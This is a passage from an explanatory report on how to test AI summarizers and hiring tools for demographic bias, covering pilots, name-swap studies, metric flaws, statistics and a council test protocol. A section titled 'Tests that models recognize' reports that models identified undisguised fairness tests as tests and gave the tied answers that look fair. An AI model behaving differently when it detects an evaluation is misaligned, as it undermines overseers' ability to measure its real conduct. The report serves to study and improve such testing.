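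Removing these summaries limits the rest of the findings. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups, but officials never used the summaries that the specialists had rejected. Even with the summaries they did receive, about six of the 26 officials who answered a survey after the first period were not fully confident in the information, and only 11 thought the summaries gave the right amount of it. The summaries also had no references to the transcript, which made them slower to check.

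The only result by group is that, for the most common nationality, outcomes did not differ significantly between officials who used the summaries and those who did not. This is weak evidence of equal treatment. If that nationality made up a fifth of the cases, and about half of its claims succeeded, only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more in success rates would have been statistically significant. The Home Office acknowledges that the pilot was too small to test for differences across all characteristics and recommends monitoring them in any wider rollout.

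It does not report results by language. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summaries may be less accurate for people whose first language is not English. The concern is reasonable, particularly because many applicants speak through an interpreter. A test would need to compare the summary with the transcript and the transcript with the recording. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the interpreter's errors for the summarizer's.

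Computing reported that the Home Office was preparing to roll out the tool. But in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, the minister Norris (2026) still described it as a tool officials had piloted. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, using AI in asylum cases may breach duties on fairness, data protection and equality. Error rates by nationality and language would help to settle the equality question.

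### AI notes in English councils

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that record a care assessment, transcribe it and summarize it in a standard template. It reports that dozens of English councils are piloting them. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, cites an Ada Lovelace Institute figure of 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care. Counts vary with the definition. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) states that over half of English councils use language models to support social workers.

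The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British organization that advises on care law. The research questions on the institute's project page, *Transcribing trust*, include why councils adopt the tools, how they measure success and how social workers use them. Interviews can answer such questions but can't measure error rates, because people can report only the mistakes they noticed.

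Some of the mistakes they notice are serious. CARE mentions official records that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. A social worker who had just met the client would probably catch such a warning in the draft, but could more easily miss an omission. According to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that social workers take full responsibility for the tools' output but differ widely in how reliable they think it is. How carefully a client's draft is checked could therefore depend on the social worker.

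Rickman's test, in which Gemma described women's health less directly than men's, used typed notes. Tools that transcribe speech can introduce errors before summarization begins. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) examined more than 3,000 errors that a commercial system made on spontaneous speech from north-east England. They describe speech recognition as performing unevenly across speakers, especially those whose dialect differs from the accents in the training data. If two clients describe the same fall, one in a Newcastle dialect and the other in standard southern English, their records may differ even if the summarizer treats both transcripts alike.

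Publishing such gaps can lead companies to reduce them. Walia and colleagues cite an audit that found commercial speech recognition worked much worse for Black speakers, and later work suggesting that the findings pressured companies to improve.

*Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence*, a study of social work in England, reports that the lack of a national framework left many social workers and employers unsure how they could use AI. The risks they named included AI altering people's voices in case records. A client's own words can matter in a care file, and a standard template leaves less room for them.

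Asking readers whether a summary seems biased is easier than comparing summaries across demographic groups, but it does not show whether the groups are treated differently. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI and clinician-written summaries of simulated patient records and saw little inaccuracy or bias in either. They thought the AI summaries were better at including important information, but fewer agreed that the AI summaries were free of superfluous detail (40.5%, compared with 91.9% for the clinician-written ones). The results are encouraging about overall quality, but the clinicians did not compare matched versions for different groups.

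### Ranking job applicants

Document retrieval ranks files by how well they match a request. The software converts the request and each file into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how similar the lists are. If v<sub>d</sub> is the embedding of a job description and v<sub>r</sub> that of a résumé, both scaled to length 1, the usual score is:

sim(r, d) = v<sub>r</sub> · v<sub>d</sub>

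The dot means the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Résumés with higher scores rank higher.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested whether a name changes an applicant's rank. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and put different first names at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams. Three embedding models built on Mistral 7B then ranked the résumés. For each model and occupation, the researchers took the top 10% and tested whether one group appeared more often than chance would explain.

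They did this with two sets of names. In the first, the White-associated names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black-associated names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two US populations. In the second, the two groups of names were about equally common.

| Names | Tests favouring White names | Tests favouring Black names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
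| White names more common | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The first row gives the paper's best-known result, but the second reverses it, so the skew in the first row seems to depend heavily on how common the names are. Real applicants' names are not matched for frequency, however, and those with rarer names would still rank lower.

The frequency counts are rough because the name lists include May, Kenya and Virginia, and a search for those words in ordinary text will also find the month, the country and the state.

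The 85.1% figure is a share of statistical tests, not of applicants, and a small gap can count as much as a large one. With the first set of names, White men's names did better than Black men's in every test, while the gap between White men and White women was significant in fewer than half. Overall, male names did better than female names in 51.9% of tests and worse in 11.1%.

Seshadri and colleagues tested four commercial embedding models in a similar way and found that they favoured different groups. In the top 10% of résumés, White women were the largest group 48% of the time with Cohere's model, while White men were the largest group 73% of the time with Mistral's. The share of tests showing a significant imbalance averaged 3.66% when the researchers analysed each job advertisement separately and 30.68% when they combined advertisements by occupation, mainly because larger samples make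 small gaps easier to detect.

In the same study, changing the name on a résumé pushed it out of the top five 45.75% of the time on average. Switching to another name from the same group had a similar effect. With Mistral's model, replacing a résumé's line breaks with spaces pushed it out 72.76% of the time.

Newer models give different results on a related task. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 language models would recommend inviting applicants to a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended inviting applicants with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-associated names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-5.4-mini,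 from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

This is good evidence that the direction of bias can differ between models. It is weaker evidence of a trend across generations, because only one model represents 2023. It also doesn't directly update Wilson and Caliskan's findings, since a model that answers yes or no about one applicant may behave differently from one that ranks hundreds.

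Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap. It gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out.

Evidence about commercial hiring software may emerge in court. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

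### Searching documents for a lawsuit

In legal discovery, lawyers often label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels to rank the rest. The results on résumés don't apply directly to this software, because a skew could come from the lawyers' sample as well as from the model.

Suppose a company has 1,000 relevant emails, 950 in English and 50 in Spanish, and the software finds 790 of the English emails and 10 of the Spanish. Recall is 0.80 overall, 0.83 in English and 0.20 in Spanish. If the case is about how the company treated its Spanish-speaking staff, the 40 Spanish emails the software missed may be the most important.

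Lawyers can check recall by reading a random sample of documents and counting how many relevant ones the software missed. Recording the language of each document would add little work. But a random sample might contain only a few relevant Spanish emails, so the lawyers would need a separate sample of Spanish documents.

### Decisions made from AI output

*BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI and chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. A skewed summary could have a much smaller effect than these recommendations, because it only changes what the reader knows and doesn't name a preferred candidate.

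A summary may also make people less likely to check the source. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, cites research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* cites one study in which experts accepted language models' suggestions with little revision, and another in which altered headlines influenced group decisions. These findings don't concern demographic groups, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a professional will open the file whenever a summary is misleading.

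*First Impressions* varies whether shoppers see the AI summary or a customer review first, and whether each is positive or negative. Researchers could adapt the design for care files by having some social workers read Mrs Adeyemi's original notes before the summary and others after it. If the order affected their decisions, councils could change it without changing the software.

None of the officials interviewed for the Home Office evaluation felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, though they could report only the effects they noticed.

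None of these studies compared the decisions of professionals given skewed summaries with those of colleagues who had read the full file. The Home Office pilot came closest, because its comparison group worked without summaries. A larger trial could safely use unfiltered summaries if a second official made the actual decision from the full transcript.

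## How a test can create or hide a difference

The scoring tool, the comparison group, the names and the number of documents can all affect whether a test finds demographic skew. A poor choice of any of these can produce a gap that the system doesn't have or hide a real one.

### Scoring tools with their own bias

Before comparing summaries, Rickman tested three sentiment tools, which score how positive or negative a text is, on the male and female versions of the care notes. A sound tool should score both versions about the same. One tool, based on the small language model DistilBERT, gave them significantly different scores, and Rickman dropped it. With that tool, even a summarizer that copied every note word for word would have looked biased.

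The other two tools, SiEBERT and Regard, passed. SiEBERT measures general sentiment, and Regard was designed to detect prejudice towards demographic groups. But their scores for the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Regard scored longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT scored them as more negative. On BART's summaries, SiEBERT's scores were more positive for women and Regard's for men, although Regard's difference fell just short of significance. Two researchers who each used one of these tools could have reported opposite biases in the same model.

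Both tools scored Gemma's summaries as more positive for women, a result made more convincing by how little else the tools agreed on. It is still unclear whom the difference harms, since a care summary can sound positive because it leaves out an illness. Rickman's word counts suggest such omissions, as they show fewer health terms for women.

Language models that label text can be biased too. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on 211 short biographies, changing only the name, and found that their labels reflected racial stereotypes. Walia and colleagues used a sample reviewed by humans to correct their AI reviewer's count of missed redactions. A test for skew would need such a sample for each group, because the AI reviewer might overlook more mistakes about one group than another.

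### Scores that can treat dialect as error

Researchers often score a summary by comparing it with a human-written one, called the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes ROUGE, a family of scores based on the words the two texts share. ROUGE-1 is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the summary, and ROUGE-2 is the same for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, divided by the length of the reference.

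Suppose the reference is "She is often falling at night". In African American English, "She be falling at night" means much the same, because "be" marks something that happens regularly.

| Summary | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She be falling at night | Same | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| She is never falling at night | Opposite | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The sentence with the opposite meaning gets the higher score on all three measures. A summarizer that kept a client's own words would lose points for it if the reference was in standard English.

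BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of spelling, so it handles paraphrases better. It turns each word or part of a word into an embedding that reflects its context, finds the closest match in the other text and averages the similarities. But the embeddings come from a language model and may be less accurate for dialect forms that were rare in its training data. BERTScore may also understate the difference between "often" and "never", because they appear in similar sentences.

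The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) cites a warning by Sun and colleagues that scores for generated text may penalize some dialects. Sun and colleagues also proposed a check, which *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) adapts. The researcher scores how similar two dialect versions of a sentence are, then how similar one of them is to a sentence with a different meaning. If the second score is at least as high as the first, the measure isn't reliable across dialects. ROUGE fails this check on the example above.

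A metric can also penalize the same kind of error more in one language than in another. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) introduced errors into texts in several Indian languages and measured how far the scores fell. Negation lowered ROUGE scores markedly in Tamil and Telugu but much less in the other languages. If a system's average ROUGE score is lower in Tamil than in Hindi, the system may be worse at Tamil, or ROUGE may just penalize some errors more heavily in Tamil.

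### The wrong baseline

In Steen and Markert's simulation, the deliberately sexist summarizer scored as the least biased of the four when the baseline was an equal split of men and women. For two groups, the score is the absolute difference between the share of male words in the summaries and the share in the baseline. A summarizer that reproduced the 62% male share of the CNN and Daily Mail articles would therefore score 0.12 against an equal split and zero against the articles.

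The published scores imply these shares of male words. XSum, the other collection, consists of BBC articles.

| Text | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Source articles | 62% | 74% |
| Random's summaries | 65% | 74% |
| Lead's summaries | 62% | 73% |
| Topic's summaries | 76% | 79% |
| Sexist's summaries | 52% | 70% |

Sexist came closest to 50% in both collections. Topic still did worse than Sexist when the source was the baseline, because it took more sentences from sports stories, which mention men more often.

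Scoring sports and family stories separately would fix this. Within each subject, Topic's summaries would have about the same gender balance as the articles, while Sexist's would have too many men in one subject and too many women in the other. But a researcher can only do this after identifying subject as the hidden cause, and in a council's files the cause could be the age of the record, the team that wrote it or something else. Steen and Markert therefore changed the names in the articles instead, so that men and women appeared in the same stories.

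Even a test that changes the names can mislead if the groups end up with different documents. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, assess applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the job applications, the rewording seemed to shift ratings against Black-associated names by 0.32 points. But there the Black-associated names were on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the other group. On applications used for both groups, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points.

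### Names that differ in more than the group

A name-swap test assumes that changing the name changes only the group it suggests. Nayeem and Rafiei's NameTrace framework tests this assumption. Among the more common names they examined, the share that at least one tokenizer keeps as a single token ranges from 64.8% for White men's names to 12.1% for Black women's. Swapping names can therefore also replace one token with several.

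To test whether splitting a name into fragments matters by itself, Nayeem and Rafiei made 200 pairs of names, with both names in each pair from the same racial and gender group. The two names had similar length and frequency, but one was a single token and the other was two or three. They put the names into prompts about a fellowship, a job, a patient's health and a loan. Partway through the model's processing, they measured the probabilities it gave to a fixed list of adjectives, such as "excellent" or "worried", and weighted each adjective by its strength on a scale from −5 to 5.

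Single-token names scored higher on average in all four settings, by 0.131 for the fellowship and 0.051 to 0.072 for the others. These gaps are small on a ten-point scale, and most of the effect came from Qwen3-4B. Llama's gaps were 0.026 or less, and Ministral's gap for loans was negative. By the end of the models' processing, the average gap had shrunk for the fellowship and reversed for the job and the patient. NameTrace is good evidence that a name swap can change more than the social signal, but it doesn't show that names split into several tokens lead to worse summaries.

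Matching names by token count removes this problem, but if most Black-associated names are split into several tokens, a test restricted to single-token names leaves out most of the people it is supposed to represent. A thorough test would use both a matched list, which helps identify the cause of a gap, and an ordinary list, which shows what people with typical names experience.

Names also suggest age and social class. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Gender had the largest effect across 300,000 answers, followed by age, popularity and race. The results depended heavily on the sentence. A test that replaced "Florence" with a name popular in the 1990s would make Mrs Adeyemi sound decades younger. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that race, status and familiarity change together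 in a name-based test, and the two commercial models it tested rated Black-associated names as the least familiar.

### Whether a name conveys a group at all

A name swap can also miss a bias if the model doesn't connect the name with the intended group. Models can often make the connection when asked. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models the names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers from four groups, and compared the answers with the race each voter had reported. Gemini 3 Flash was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard statistical method, which combines surnames with census data for the area.

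| Voter's reported race | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Black | 81.7% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 51.2% | 48.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini identified fewer than half of the Black voters as Black, so a test that used ordinary Black voters' names might find no difference only because the model didn't infer race from the names.

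Dasanaike's prompt made the models choose a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) gave models first names strongly associated with one group but allowed them to answer "Unknown". GPT-5.2 identified Black users from their names in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the source of the names. GPT-5.2 was right 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated the user's race.

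Tonneau and colleagues compared four ways of signalling race in requests for advice: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit label. They tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, at least two signals gave significant racial gaps in opposite directions. A researcher who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time. Names were among the more consistent signals, but they usually showed little difference between groups, while dialect and explicit labels often showed more.

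A broader objection is that names are weak evidence of who people are. *What's in a Name?* compares the gender and race that 19,924 authors of social science articles reported in a survey with the guesses of name-based software. The most popular gender tool was wrong for only 4.6% of people overall, but name-based tools misgendered 43% of Chinese women and misclassified the race of 80% of Black people from highly educated families. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute".

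This objection is most serious for comparisons of real files that infer people's groups from their names. Suppose a system's recall is ten percentage points lower for one of two groups, but 20% of the people assigned to each group actually belong to the other. If those mistakes are unrelated to the system's errors, the measured gap will be only six points. A swap test avoids this problem because the researcher assigns the names. But its results apply only to people whose names clearly suggest a group, and many Black people have names that suggest no particular race.

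### Tests that models recognize

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names from four racial groups, the models ranked them equally every time. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, so a tie was the obvious answer whatever the model's preferences, and the equal rankings don't show that the models are fair. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, 89% of the models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias, though the question didn't suggest that answer.

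The researchers therefore hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality. Models identified these as fairness tests unprompted only 2% of the time. When a multiple-choice question included that answer, they selected it for 70% of the disguised tests, but also for 74% of similar sets of applications with no racial comparison, so the question's wording produced most of these answers.

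In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's position by about twice the size of the largest demographic effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that order mattered more. If a ranking test always lists one group first, an effect of order could look like an effect of race.

### Differences between two runs

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers vary between identical runs by putting 16 invented patient cases through a clinical agent ten times each. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a decision differed between two runs 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%), for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

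Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero removed the variation in three of four models that ran on the researchers' own computer, but not in a model that ran on a company's servers. A council that uses a summarizer at a higher temperature should also test it at that temperature, because otherwise it is testing a different system.

Summarizing the same text twice shows how much variation to expect without a swap, but comparing that figure with the number of changes after a swap can still hide a real effect. Suppose a summary keeps a fact with probability p when the person is a man and q when the person is a woman. The chance that the two summaries differ is:

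p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the average rate at which each version differs from a rerun of itself. The gap between men and women adds only the square of its size. If p is 0.90 and q is 0.88, the part in brackets is 0.1956 and the gap of 0.02 adds 0.0004. In 1,000 pairs, about 196 would differ, and fewer than one of those would be due to the gap.

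The direction of the changes is more informative. Of those 196 pairs, about 108 would keep the fact only for the man and 88 only for the woman. McNemar's test compares that split with what coin tosses would produce. Because 196 tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time, the test would not detect this gap without more documents.

### Many comparisons

If a system treats every group the same, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Rickman, like Vohra and Ravikiran, used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results reported as significant.

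The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. With five tests, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.029, 0.041 and 0.30, the third is the last to fall below its threshold, so the first three count as significant. Without correction, the fourth would count too. The correction works only if the researcher includes every test, not just the promising ones.

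### How many documents a test needs

Suppose a summarizer includes an important fact for 90% of men and 88% of women. Among 100,000 files, half of them about women, that gap would mean 1,000 more women whose summaries lacked the fact than if their rate matched the men's. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% threshold, the number of independent documents needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800

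The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With 600 documents in each group, the test would miss the gap about four times in five. Summarizing each of those 600 documents six times doesn't produce 3,600 independent observations, because an unusual file could affect all six of its summaries.

A swap test can need fewer documents, because both versions of a file contain the same facts. The second bracket in the formula becomes the share of pairs in which the two summaries differ. If 5% of pairs differ, about 980 pairs are enough. If the summaries vary so much between runs that 19.6% differ, the test still needs about 3,800 pairs.

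Finding no significant difference does not prove that two groups are treated equally. If an AI tool found the relevant fact in exactly 90% of 300 men's files and 90% of 300 women's files, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would still run from −4.8 to +4.8 percentage points. In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin in advance, such as two points, and claim equality only if the whole interval lies inside it. With 3,800 files in each group and the same 90% rates, the interval would be about −1.3 to +1.3 points, which would pass.

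*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* shows how one study can establish equality on one outcome but not another. Its larger experiment tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction. All differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid prescriptions, however, the smaller experiment on four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, so the researchers report only that they detected no difference.

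Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant racial or gender gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons. With extra data on job rankings, they could rule out a penalty against Black applicants as large as the biggest racial penalty an earlier study had reported for rankings. They could not rule out one that large for loans or emergency care. They also tested their method by planting artificial gaps in the data. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

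### A test protocol

A council that wanted to test a summarizer on files like Mrs Adeyemi's could take these steps:

1. Before anyone sees a summary, social workers mark the facts that each one must include, such as the two falls, and the council decides how large a gap between groups it would accept.
2. A small pilot measures how often two summaries of the same file differ. The council uses the result to calculate how many files it needs.
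3. Researchers write versions of each file for each group, with several names per group. They check the names' age, frequency and token count, and include a second name from the same group as a control. Another set of versions states the group outright.
4. The system summarizes every version, including the unchanged file, at least twice, in random order and at the settings the council will use.
5. Researchers test the scoring method on identical notes about different groups, on dialect and on summaries with a fact deliberately removed. People who don't know which group each summary belongs to check a sample from every group.
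6. As a further check, researchers tell the system to favour one group and confirm that the test detects it.
7. For each essential fact, researchers count the pairs in which only one group's summary includes it. They test the direction of the difference, correct for the number of tests and report a confidence interval. They also read the pairs with the largest differences, because opposite errors can cancel out in the totals.
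8. The council records each result as a gap, as equality within the chosen margin or as inconclusive, and repeats the test whenever the supplier changes the model.
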